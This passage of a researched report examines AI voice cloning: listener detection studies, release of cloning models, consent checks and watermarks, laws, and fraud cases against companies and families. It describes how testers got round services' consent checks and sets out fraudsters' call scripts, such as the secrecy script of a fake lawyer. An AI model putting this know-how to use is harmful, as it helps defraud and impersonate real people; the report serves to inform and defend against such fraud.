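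Many listeners said they relied on background noise, but Barrington and colleagues found that it did not help. Small imperfections in human speech may have helped more. The six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real and contained mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

Lavan and colleagues removed such cues by stripping breaths and noise from both real and cloned clips and regenerating clones that had obvious faults. They had cloned 40 people's voices, again with ElevenLabs, from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, which is not a significant difference. A second group of 50, who also heard AI voices that copied no real person, called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human.

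These results show how good a polished clone can sound, but the editing also made the real voices less lifelike. The clones were made from four minutes of speech, which is far more than a few seconds. People start to doubt real voices when convincing fakes are around. Listeners called 81% of the real recordings human when the only artificial voices were invented ones, but 62% of the same recordings when the artificial voices were clones.

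It is unclear how much of the fall from 73% in 2023 to about 61% in 2025 is due to better cloning software, because the studies used different speakers, clips and instructions. Both later studies also tested clones from older systems than the 2026 ones described above, and Lavan and colleagues collected their responses in October 2024. Current clones are therefore probably harder to spot than these figures suggest.

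Software may already imitate people's voices better than actors do. In five experiments with 2,215 people, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*) found that fake political speeches were harder to detect when the audio came from text-to-speech software than from voice actors. Most of the listeners would have known the politicians' voices.

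Short training doesn't seem to help people tell AI voices from human ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners' brains responded differently to the two kinds of voice after brief practice, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart.

### A relative on the phone

Volunteers who have to sort real voices from fake ones expect to hear fakes, and the resulting suspicion is probably one reason why Mai and colleagues' listeners rejected so many real clips. A relative who picks up the phone at night has no such warning. Barrington and colleagues' first experiment is a better guide here because its listeners did not know about the clones, and they usually accepted them. Even so, those listeners were concentrating on who was speaking. Barrington and colleagues note that people in real situations may pay less attention to the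 voice and be easier to fool.

Fear and poor sound make the relative's task even harder. Mai and colleagues let volunteers replay each clip as often as they liked, in calm conditions and with nothing at stake. A parent hears a sobbing voice once, over a phone line, and an accomplice may take over the call before the parent has heard much of it.

The relative has two advantages over the volunteers in Barrington and colleagues' and Lavan and colleagues' studies. She knows the voice, whereas the volunteers were judging strangers' voices, and she can ask a question and listen to how the caller answers. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to draw out a longer conversation, since longer and less scripted speech was easier to judge. Fraudsters' stories make this harder by giving the relative a reason to hurry.

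It is not clear which of these effects is stronger. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) took a step towards measuring them by placing human and synthetic voices in realistic phone-scam scripts and varying the manner of speaking. It notes that most earlier experiments used short, neutral clips with no story around them.

The existing experiments fit an employee's situation better. A clerk who barely knows the chief executive's voice is much like the volunteers who heard one real clip, did not expect a fake and usually accepted the clone.

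## How cloning tools reached the public and what checks they apply

The clones that most listeners accepted in Barrington and colleagues' experiment came from ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Few fraudsters could build a voice cloner from a research paper, so most rely on someone to offer the method on a website or publish a free model that runs on a home computer. A website's owner can check and ban customers, but nobody supervises a model once people have downloaded it.

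### From paper to public tool

Google's researchers published the speaker-encoder method in June 2018 without releasing their software. Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, rebuilt it and, in *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), calls the result the first public implementation. He replaced the component that turns spectrograms into sound with a newer one, which made the software fast enough to run in real time. According to ecosyste.ms' *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning*, the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was created on 26 May 2019. By October 2024, more than 52,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it.

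The software was free, but it was a tool for hobbyists. Its guide, also called *Real-Time Voice Cloning* (2019), listed the programming language Python and a graphics card as requirements.

People without those skills got an easier option when ElevenLabs released a test version of its speech software, which Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events* dates to 23 January 2023. ForkLog reported that any registered user could upload a recording of more than a minute and get a cloned voice. The release came four and a half years after Google's paper. Other companies may have run cloning websites earlier, which would shorten that gap, and ElevenLabs may not have used Google's method.

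Microsoft published VALL-E in the same month, but only as a paper and a web page of audio samples. VALL-E X, a multilingual version, followed two months later, according to Slator's *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator*. Slator adds that Microsoft trained on speech from open collections, so outsiders could use similar material. In August 2023 an outside team released its own trained version of VALL-E X for anyone to download, and facts.dev's *VALL-E-X* lists two other rebuilds of VALL-E.

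*VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, trained on over 2 million hours of speech in 30 languages, that clones a voice from a short recording. In 2026 the VoxCPM team published the trained model and the tools to run it under a licence that allows free use, along with a demonstration that works in a web browser.

| Method | Paper | Website for ordinary users | Free model to run at home | Wait from paper to free model |
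|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker encoder (Google) | June 2018 | By January 2023 (ElevenLabs, method uncertain) | May 2019 (Jemine) | About a year |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | January 2023 (ElevenLabs, from over a minute of audio) | August 2023 (outside rebuild of VALL-E X) | About seven months |
| VoxCPM2 | June 2026 | By June 2026 (the team's demonstration) | By June 2026 | None |

The wait between a paper and a public cloning tool depends mostly on whether the developers publish the trained model or leave others to rebuild it. Casanova and colleagues released YourTTS with their paper in December 2021, more than a year before Microsoft held VALL-E back, so the wait has not simply shrunk with time.

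### Developers who held back

On its *VALL-E Family* page, Microsoft warned that people could misuse VALL-E to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. It wrote that any version for use on real people's voices should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech. According to a Register article by Thomas Claburn, Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2, citing misuse.

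Microsoft was less cautious with a later speech model, VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code eleven days later because, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". By then volunteers had put a backup copy online, which shows how little power a developer has to withdraw a model after publishing it.

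OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and, until a preview in March 2024, used it only with voices it had chosen. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company began showing it to policymakers in the summer of 2023, then used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies that September and for six preset voices for developers in November, with professional actors supplying the samples. The March preview let a few partners clone other people's voices. One partner, a hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. In June 2024 OpenAI said that Voice Engine was still not widely available, and that its new GPT-4o model would speak only in preset voices.

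Access has since widened. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced in December 2025 that OpenAI's custom voices would be more broadly available, but only to "eligible customers". OpenAI's current documentation still limits voices made from a recording to those customers, but any paying developer can create an invented voice from a written description. Other companies have been more open. By June 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was letting US customers outside Illinois clone a voice from a short clip, according to a copy of its instructions in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

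Withholding voice cloning models delayed public access, but not by much. Outsiders took seven months to produce a free model based on Microsoft's work, though theirs may have been worse than the original. OpenAI kept its model from fraudsters for longer and used the delay to tell banks to stop relying on voice checks. But ElevenLabs had already been offering cloned voices for 14 months when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Fraudsters could use a competitor's model instead, so the delay probably did more to protect OpenAI's reputation than to keep criminals from cloning voices.

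### How services check for consent

Within a week of ElevenLabs releasing its voice-cloning tool, users of the internet forum 4chan were posting celebrities' cloned voices reading racist and homophobic slurs, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023). On 1 February, ElevenLabs said it would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content and launch a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

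None of those measures established whether the person in the recording had agreed. In 2024 Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* examined eight cloning tools and found that most made little or no effort to check. Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, ran an experiment in 2025, which Brookman (2025) described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available online audio, using six free or cheap services with different safeguards, and easily succeeded with four.

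| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | More than a name and email |
| Speechify | Same | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Same | Name, email or both |
| Lovo | Same | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | User must record the voice live | More than a name and email |
| Descript | Speaker must read out a consent statement | Name, email or both |

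Resemble AI's check was weaker than it looks in the table. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports got round it easily, because it could not distinguish a live speaker from a recording. Only Descript's check held up reasonably well, although Descript asked for little proof of who the customer was. Four of the six services had no real check, so a fraudster could have found one to use. That proportion may not hold for all cloning services, because Consumer Reports chose the six to show a range of practices.

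A spoken consent statement works better than a ticked box because the target has to take part. Existing recordings of a person will hardly ever contain the required words. OpenAI asks for a recording of a set sentence in one of 16 languages, plus a separate sample of the voice to copy. Its software rejects the recording if the speaker departs from the script, and rejects the sample if the two voices don't match. But NBC Miami noted that a fraudster could fake the statement Descript requires by using a clone from another service. The protection a strict service offers therefore depends partly on how strict its competitors are.

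Some services also block particular voices. OpenAI recommended in March 2024 that any widely available cloning service keep a "no-go voice list" to prevent the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent people. Two months later, a British nonprofit tried to clone the voices of eight politicians on six services. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that ElevenLabs blocked the five American and British politicians but cloned the three from continental Europe, including the French president. The other five services let the researchers clone every voice they tried. Even a complete list of politicians and celebrities would not protect a grandchild whose voice is on social media or the finance director of a medium-sized company.

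A test in 2026 suggested that newer checks can be just as weak. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined Speechify for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July. By then Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud, but the students found that the software did not check whether the words matched it. Users could also upload an audio file instead, and then only had to tick a box. The students cloned the voice of a private person and, from a speech, that of Joe Biden. The service also let them use the voices to read several known scam scripts, including a call from a tearful grandchild asking for bail money. The document was written to support prosecuting one company, so it is no guide to the whole industry, but it describes the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

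Outsiders know little about how often such checks succeed. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed (Biometric Update, *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*). She asked ElevenLabs how many users had tried to clone a blocked voice, how many had succeeded, and how many accounts the company had banned for fraud (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### Watermarks and the choice of tool

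A watermark is a faint pattern that cloning software adds to the sound it generates. Listeners should not notice it, but a detector built for it can identify which company's software made the audio. If the company keeps customer records, it may then be able to trace the audio to an account. This is why Consumer Reports recommended that companies add watermarks and collect customers' payment card details.

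OpenAI watermarked the audio from Voice Engine, and it tells users of its invented voices to preserve any such marks. Watermarks depend on the user's cooperation, because someone who runs a free model at home can choose one that adds no mark or remove the step that adds it. Finding a mark is good evidence that a voice is synthetic, but if a detector finds none, the voice could be real or could come from another company's software or a downloaded model.

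A person answering the phone has no watermark detector, let alone one for each company's watermark. A phone company could run detectors on its network, but it would mostly catch people who had used services that watermark their audio.

Brookman argues for regulating the services anyway because fraudsters mostly use commercial tools rather than building their own. If so, strict checks would stop some of them and make others easier to trace. Recordings can help investigators even without a watermark. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for an automated call telling people not to vote. By 25 January, Pindrop, a voice security company, had identified the software used. That call went to thousands of people and left recordings to examine, but a single call to a grandparent usually leaves none. Fraudsters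 could also switch to free models as good as VoxCPM2 if commercial services become stricter.

### What the law requires

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* reported. It applied a 1991 law that restricts calls with artificial or prerecorded voices unless the recipient has agreed to them. The man behind the Biden calls later faced a $6 million fine from the commission. The ruling is mainly useful against mass calling, since cloning a grandson's voice to get money is already fraud.

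In March 2025, the United States had no federal law specifically against faking a person's voice without consent, according to Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025). Biometric Update reported that several bills on deepfakes and impersonation were before Congress in April 2026. Among state laws, the Consumer Federation of America cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice, and laws against digital forgery in Pennsylvania and Washington. xAI does not offer its cloning service in Illinois, possibly because the state has an unusually strict law on biometric data.

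Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

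India also amended its rules for online platforms in 2026, strengthening requirements to label synthetic content and make it traceable, according to Seth (2026) in *When your voice is no longer proof*. Such labels can help people judge clips on social media and give regulators grounds to penalise companies that omit them. They do much less for someone answering a phone call, because a fraudster has no reason to disclose that the voice is fake.

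## Fraud against firms

Executives were practical targets for voice cloning years before most private individuals because they give interviews and address shareholders. A fraudster who needed several minutes of a chief executive's speech in 2019 could usually find it online. The table lists the best-known cases in which fraudsters reportedly imitated a voice to get money from a company or its owner.

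| Date | Target | Person imitated | Money sent | Who says the fraudsters used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | British energy company | Chief executive of its German parent | €220,000 | The company's insurer |
| Early 2020 | Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company | Director of the parent company | About $35 million | Investigators in the United Arab Emirates |
| January 2024 | Arup, a British engineering firm | Chief financial officer and other colleagues | About $25 million | Hong Kong police and Arup |
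| July 2024 | Ferrari | Chief executive | None | Unnamed people who knew of the incident |
| February 2025 | Italian business owners | Italy's defence minister | Nearly €1 million, later frozen | Press reports |
| July 2024 to February 2026 | Thousands of companies | Chief executives and outside lawyers | About $129 million | US prosecutors |
| January 2026 | Swiss entrepreneur | Business partner | Several million francs | Cantonal police |

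Few victims record such calls, so the person who was fooled is often the only witness to the voice. That person may not be able to tell from memory whether the voice was cloned or imitated by a skilled impostor.

### Voices that the victims recognised

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his superior in Germany. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised his superior's slight German accent and the melody of his speech, and he paid. The caller rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. No reimbursement had arrived, and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the executive refused. The fraudsters had meanwhile moved the first payment from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere.

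The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, described the case to The Wall Street Journal that August without naming its client. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud specialist at the insurer, believed the callers had used commercial speech software. He had tried such a product on his own voice and found the copy convincing.

Kirsch's test shows that a clone was feasible in 2019, but a good mimic could also have made the call. Jemine's free version of Google's speaker encoder came out about two months after the call, so the fraudsters would have needed a commercial product or considerable skill to make a clone. The best evidence for software is that the executive knew the voice being imitated, which would have made him much harder for an ordinary impostor to fool.

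In the Hong Kong case, the manager of a Japanese company's branch took a call early in 2020 from someone whose voice he recognised as that of a director of the parent company. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition and needed the manager to authorise transfers. The manager sent about $35 million, following instructions in e-mails apparently from the director and a lawyer who was supposedly coordinating the deal. The case came to light in October 2021, when Forbes found a US court filing about it. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates were asking for American help to trace about $400,000 of the stolen money that had reached US accounts.

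According to the filing, the fraudsters used "deep voice" technology to imitate the director, and at least 17 people took part. The claim comes from a government, which gives it more weight than an insurer's opinion. But the investigators were requesting bank records, so they did not need to explain how they knew that the voice was artificial. The e-mails would also have reassured the manager, and the filing does not contain enough information to separate their effect from that of the voice.

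### Calls that answered a doubt

The Arup case is better evidence that a fake call can change what an employee does. A finance worker in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing until a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. The worker then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later after contacting head office.

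Hong Kong police announced in February 2024 that fraudsters had targeted a company worker with a video call on which everyone else was fake. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the meeting in advance, using public video of the real people and adding artificial voices. The figures on the screen gave instructions and hardly conversed with the worker. Arup confirmed in May that it was the company involved and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

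The police account of the Arup fraud is easier to believe than a claim that a single phone voice was cloned, because a gang would struggle to find actors who looked and sounded like several of the worker's colleagues. Gilbert Chikli ran boss frauds long before voice cloning, and his gang tried something similar with a silicone mask of a French minister, but most targets saw through it. It is impossible to say how much the voices contributed to Arup's loss, because the worker also saw familiar faces.

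A few months later, fraudsters tried to deceive an executive at Ferrari. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that he had received WhatsApp messages apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but sent from an unfamiliar number. The messages mentioned a big acquisition and a non-disclosure agreement that a lawyer would send. A phone call followed, in a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the matter was confidential and the deal required a currency transaction.

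The executive noticed a slight mechanical quality in the voice and asked a question that the real Vigna could have answered, and the caller hung up. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the incident, and Ferrari declined to comment. The mechanical sound is direct evidence that the caller used software, but it is not strong evidence because it rests on one listener's impression over a phone line.

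The two calls probably used software differently. The Arup fraudsters could play prepared speech because the worker expected instructions, whereas the Ferrari caller had to answer the executive in real time. That would have required live voice conversion or typing very quickly into text-to-speech software. A cloned voice that works in live conversation is more useful to a fraudster, but it also lets a suspicious listener ask questions.

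### A minister and a business partner

In February 2025, callers posing as Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, or as members of his staff asked some of the country's richest business people for money. They said the money would free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The fashion designer Giorgio Armani was among the reported targets. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million and later told the Italian press that it had all seemed real. Police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

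Chikli's gang had already made millions from nearly the same story, with a French defence minister in place of the Italian one, which weakens the case that the later scheme needed software. Press reports presumed that the Italian minister's voice was a clone, mostly because it sounded like him. Crosetto has made many public speeches, so a fraudster could easily have found recordings to clone, but a mimic could have studied the same recordings.

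The Swiss entrepreneur's case is different because the fraudsters imitated a business partner. In January 2026, police in the canton of Schwyz reported that he had sent several million francs after hearing the imitated voice on the phone, which they attributed to AI. A business partner may have little speech online, so this is the only case in the table where the ability to clone from a short recording could have made a real difference. To confirm that it did, police would have to establish where the fraudsters obtained the partner's voice.

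### The Manhattan indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), describes victims all over the world. Police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August, and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September. The United States has asked for the extradition of all three.

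No court has tested the charges. Sheetrit's lawyers told Kapko that their client "has no connection to this matter" (*Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, 2026). Soall's lawyers did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News (*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026).

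The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six losses from the indictment:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
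| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses total about $31.9 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), so about three-quarters of the alleged total has no public breakdown. Kapko also lists a New York investment company as having lost $2.8 million. But Brinsa, who quotes from the indictment in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, writes that an employee of this firm authorised a wire of about $2.85 million and that the firm's back office stopped it. Brinsa's account is more detailed and would explain why the prosecutors' list of losses omits the firm.

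#### The calls

Prosecutors say that the group looked for employees, usually in accounting, who could approve large wire transfers. Most approaches allegedly began with an e-mail sent through an electronic signature service, in which the sender posed as the chief executive, claimed to be working on a confidential transaction, and asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An employee at the New York firm received one on 8 October 2024. According to Brinsa, it also named an outside lawyer for the employee to contact to set up a call later that day.

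The group then tried to get the employee on a phone or video call, in which software allegedly imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive passed the employee on to the lawyer, also played by an accomplice, who eventually told the employee how much to send and to which account.

The group generally used the names of real lawyers, often at one of the 50 largest law firms in the world, so an employee who looked up the name would probably have found a real person. The supposed lawyer also seemed to confirm the executive's story independently, although both callers belonged to the group.

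Soall allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers and kept a handwritten script entitled "Lawyer Call". Brinsa quotes a passage in which the lawyer says that the law requires special secrecy because the company being bought is publicly listed. If an employee asks whether any colleagues have signed the agreement, the lawyer is to reply that the chief executive expected this question and that nobody else has signed yet. After that, consulting a colleague would seem to break both the agreement and the chief executive's confidence.

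Reports differ on whether software also produced the lawyers' voices. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, writes that the men used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, and Kapko's account is similar. The Associated Press report opens by saying that the men used AI to impersonate both executives and lawyers, but its description of the calls mentions AI only for the chief executive, as does Brinsa's. An employee who has never spoken to a particular London lawyer would not know the lawyer's voice, so cloning it would add little. A clone might still help if the employee looked for the lawyer's speeches online, or if the call included video.

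The lawyer's part also involved the most conversation, which is easier to handle by speaking than by typing words into speech software. In the scheme prosecutors describe, the chief executive could make a brief request in a familiar voice and leave the explanations to a man with a script.

#### The money

According to prosecutors, the victims' money went to accounts in nine countries, including Portugal, Slovakia, Singapore and China. The group then allegedly converted it to cryptocurrency and shared it out. All three men face money laundering charges, and prosecutors say Hazan and Sheetrit laundered the proceeds.

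Hazan allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994 and had handled more than $400 million in the previous three years. Greig's article gives $400 million as the total since 1994, but Kapko and Bot Mutiny, which follows the Justice Department's release, give it as the three-year total. If the boast is true, Hazan handled over three times as much as this scheme took, so most of his business came from other crimes. A criminal group could then have bought laundering as a service, much as it could buy a subscription to a voice cloning website. Hazan was convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

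#### The evidence for AI

The Justice Department's press release uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology, but the indictment, according to Brinsa, uses "artificial intelligence", so the release's wording is not evidence of an unusual tool. Bot Mutiny notes that the release does not identify any product or explain how the imitation worked.

Prosecutors probably have better evidence than the insurer had in 2019. They quote a handwritten script and a defendant's boasts, which suggests they have seen some of the group's papers or messages. This material could include cloned recordings or payments to a cloning service, but prosecutors have not made any such evidence public. A trial would examine whether the group used software to produce the chief executives' voices and, if so, how often.

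The Associated Press reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. The six itemised losses average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid, which is just over 1% of targets even if there were only 2,000. The number of victims may be higher, because prosecutors may have listed the larger losses, but most targets evidently did not pay. It is unclear how many received a call with a cloned voice, and some may have ignored the e-mail.

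### What cloning added

Fraudsters were taking similar amounts from companies before any of these cases. In June 2016, Israeli prosecutors charged four immigrants from France with cheating five European companies out of about $10 million, according to *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* (2016). They allegedly used fake e-mail accounts and forged documents. In one of the frauds, they posed as an employee of the fashion house Chanel and persuaded the perfume retailer ICI Paris XL to send almost $6.2 million to a Bulgarian bank account. That is more than all but one of the six losses that the Manhattan prosecutors itemised.

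The 2016 group took an average of $2 million per company, compared with $5.3 million for the six companies in the Manhattan case. Cloning may explain some of the difference, but the comparison is weak. Prosecutors choose which losses to itemise, prices rose in the decade between the cases, and the later group allegedly had a professional launderer who could handle larger sums.

A cloned voice is most useful to fraudsters when the victim knows the person being imitated, as the head of the British energy company and the branch manager in Hong Kong did. Senior people like them can often authorise larger payments, so cloning may have given fraudsters access to more lucrative victims. But as the Ferrari case shows, someone who knows the chief executive personally also knows what to ask to test the caller.

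Software also makes it easier to imitate many people. A human mimic might need days of practice to sound like one executive, and would have to start again for the next company. Cloning software can copy a new executive's voice within minutes, which suits a group approaching thousands of firms. If the allegations are accurate, cloning saved the group time, but the group still had to find out who could approve payments at each company, write to them in the executive's name and have someone ready to play the lawyer.

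The Arup worker doubted the written message and might have ignored it if the fake call had not changed their mind. This is the clearest sign that a fake call can bring in money that a written message would not. Companies have spent years teaching staff to distrust e-mails, and a call from a familiar voice or face can overcome that distrust. In the Manhattan case, too, the calls allegedly followed an e-mail that a careful employee might have questioned.

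The drop in the reference audio needed for cloning, from minutes to a few seconds, probably mattered much less to these frauds, because nearly all the people fraudsters imitated held senior positions and most had made public recordings. The 2019 and 2020 calls took place before VALL-E and before ElevenLabs offered cloning to the public, so if those voices were clones, older methods were good enough. Later software made convincing clones cheaper and easier to produce, which may have helped newer groups more than the shorter recordings did.

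The attempts on two American banks in the Manhattan case show how little the outcome can depend on the voice. In October 2024, the New York employee believed the callers and authorised the payment, but back-office colleagues stopped it. About a month later, according to prosecutors, the bank in Rhode Island lost $2.68 million to the same routine.

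## Fraud against families

In the Manhattan case, according to prosecutors, a brief request came in an executive's voice and a man with a script explained it. Family emergency scams divided the work in much the same way long before voice cloning. One caller sounds like a relative in trouble and says very little, while another poses as a lawyer, police officer or kidnapper and does most of the talking.

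### How the call runs

In February 2020, a Philadelphia lawyer was driving to his office when he got a call and heard his son crying, according to *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Schildhorn, 2023). The son said he had hit a pregnant woman's car, had been arrested, and might have a broken nose. He gave his father the name and number of a public defender. When Schildhorn promised to call him back, the son said he couldn't take calls because the police had his phone.

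The man posing as a public defender called before Schildhorn had finished looking him up. He said bail was $150,000 and gave Schildhorn a number for the court. The man who answered asked for the case number and said the judge had lowered bail to $90,000. The supposed lawyer then offered to post the bond himself if Schildhorn wired him $9,000 from kiosks that turned out to be for bitcoin. He also said he was leaving for the airport in two hours.

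The crying kept the fake son's part short and gave him an excuse for sounding different. The confiscated phone explained why his father couldn't ring him. The court seemed to confirm the lawyer's story, but Schildhorn had got its number from the lawyer. The calls all came within a few minutes, and Schildhorn had no time to think until he was on his way to the bank. He phoned his daughter-in-law, who reached his son at work, and the son made a video call to show he was fine.

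In fake kidnappings, the caller makes a threat instead of posing as a lawyer. *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro's (2026) statement to the same Senate committee, describes a call she received in Martinez, California, on 14 May 2026. A man told her that her 37-year-old daughter had seen a cocaine deal and been seized by a drug cartel. He ordered her to keep her phone charged, stay on the line, and be silent in shops while he listened. Over five and a half hours, she and her husband sent four payments, of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200, to be collected in cash in Mexico. The man then said he had released her daughter outside a supermarket. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, phoned her, and learned that she was at work.

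Del Mastro heard her daughter's voice only twice during the scam. The first time, the voice cried and apologised, and then the callers "just cut it off", she told Quigley (2026) in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*. About four hours later, the voice said that it was sorry and loved her. A harsher man then took over, and the couple sent the last $1,200.

If software made that voice, it needed to produce only a few seconds of speech, which the gang could have prepared the day before. Almost any daughter might say those words, so a gang could reuse the script and change only the voice. The gang also avoids the Ferrari caller's problem, because a parent who hears one sentence and then a threat has little chance to ask a question.

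### What the victims heard

The table lists cases in which victims, reporters or police suspected a cloned voice.

| Date | Place | Voice | Money lost | Basis for suspecting AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Philadelphia | Son | None | The father's inference |
| January 2023 | Scottsdale, Arizona | Daughter | None | The mother's belief |
| April 2025 | Huangshi, China | Three grandsons | 60,000 yuan, later repaid | The grandmothers' certainty about the voices |
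| May 2026 | Martinez, California | Daughter | $5,400 | The mother's recognition of the voice |
| Reported August 2026 | Kolkata, India | Acquaintance | 95,990 rupees | The victim's recognition of the voice |
| 2026 | Hong Kong | Father | HK$1 million | A police warning that fraudsters may be using AI |
| Reported September 2026 | Not stated | Wife | None | The husband's guess |

The best-known case is Jennifer DeStefano's, which Karimi reported for CNN in *‘Mom, these bad men have me’* (2023). On 20 January that year, DeStefano was outside a dance studio in Scottsdale when she heard a girl sob "Mom! I messed up!" The voice sounded like her 15-year-old daughter Brianna, who was away training for a ski race. A man demanded $1 million, then $50,000. Other mothers at the studio soon learned that Brianna was safe, but DeStefano didn't believe them until she spoke to her daughter.

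The dispatcher who took the emergency call immediately recognised "a very popular scam". DeStefano also reported the scam call to the local police. According to CBN, they told her it was most likely a prank and they would not investigate, because nobody had kidnapped the girl. Law enforcement had not verified any use of AI when Karimi wrote. Two months later DeStefano testified at a Senate hearing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) page lists her as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam".

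There are reasons to doubt that label. Hany Farid, who later worked on the ElevenLabs listening experiments, told Karimi that, as far as he knew, the software of the time could not make a clone sound like a terrified child, though he couldn't rule it out. The call came three days before ElevenLabs released its test version, so the callers would have needed another tool to clone a voice. Fake kidnappers had also long played generic recordings of screams.

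DeStefano says that she and the voice had several exchanges, which a cloned voice could have managed only with live voice conversion or very fast typing. The recording of the emergency call suggests a shorter conversation. On it, another mother tells the dispatcher that the man won't let DeStefano talk to her daughter, and DeStefano shouts in the background that she wants to. A gang with only a few prepared clips would behave like that, but so would one whose actress could only sob convincingly. DeStefano also told Karimi that Brianna is not a "screamer" and usually contains her feelings. She believed the voice even though the behaviour was out of character for Brianna.

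Schildhorn's evidence of voice cloning is weaker than it sounds. He was sure of the voice because it had his son's exact cadence. But in February 2020 the free cloning software was Jemine's rebuild of Google's method, which relied on speaker embeddings that captured rhythm poorly. A clone from that software would probably have failed to reproduce the cadence he recognised. The callers might have had a better commercial tool, but would then have needed more of his son's speech. The broken nose is also an old excuse for a voice that doesn't quite match, and a gang with a good clone would have had less need for it.

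A clone is more plausible in Del Mastro's case, because speech software had improved in the six years since Schildhorn's call. Still, the headlines on Quigley's article and Arshad's retelling in Fortune that October present the use of AI as fact, and neither article gives evidence for it beyond the mother's recognition of the voice. Del Mastro's written statement doesn't mention AI, although she submitted it for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). Martinez police were still investigating when Arshad wrote.

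Two details in her statement suggest that the caller had not prepared enough to clone her daughter's voice. He began by asking who she was, and before she heard the voice he asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. The second question could lead a mother to mistake any panicking woman for her daughter. But a well-prepared caller might also ask who had answered, to make sure he had reached the right person.

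In the Kolkata case, which involved no sobbing, Seth writes that a 67-year-old man got a call from someone who sounded like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in a private hospital and needed money, and the man paid within the hour. The real Ajoy had not called. The only evidence of cloning in Seth's column is the likeness of the voice, and an ordinary impostor would find an acquaintance easier to imitate than a son or daughter.

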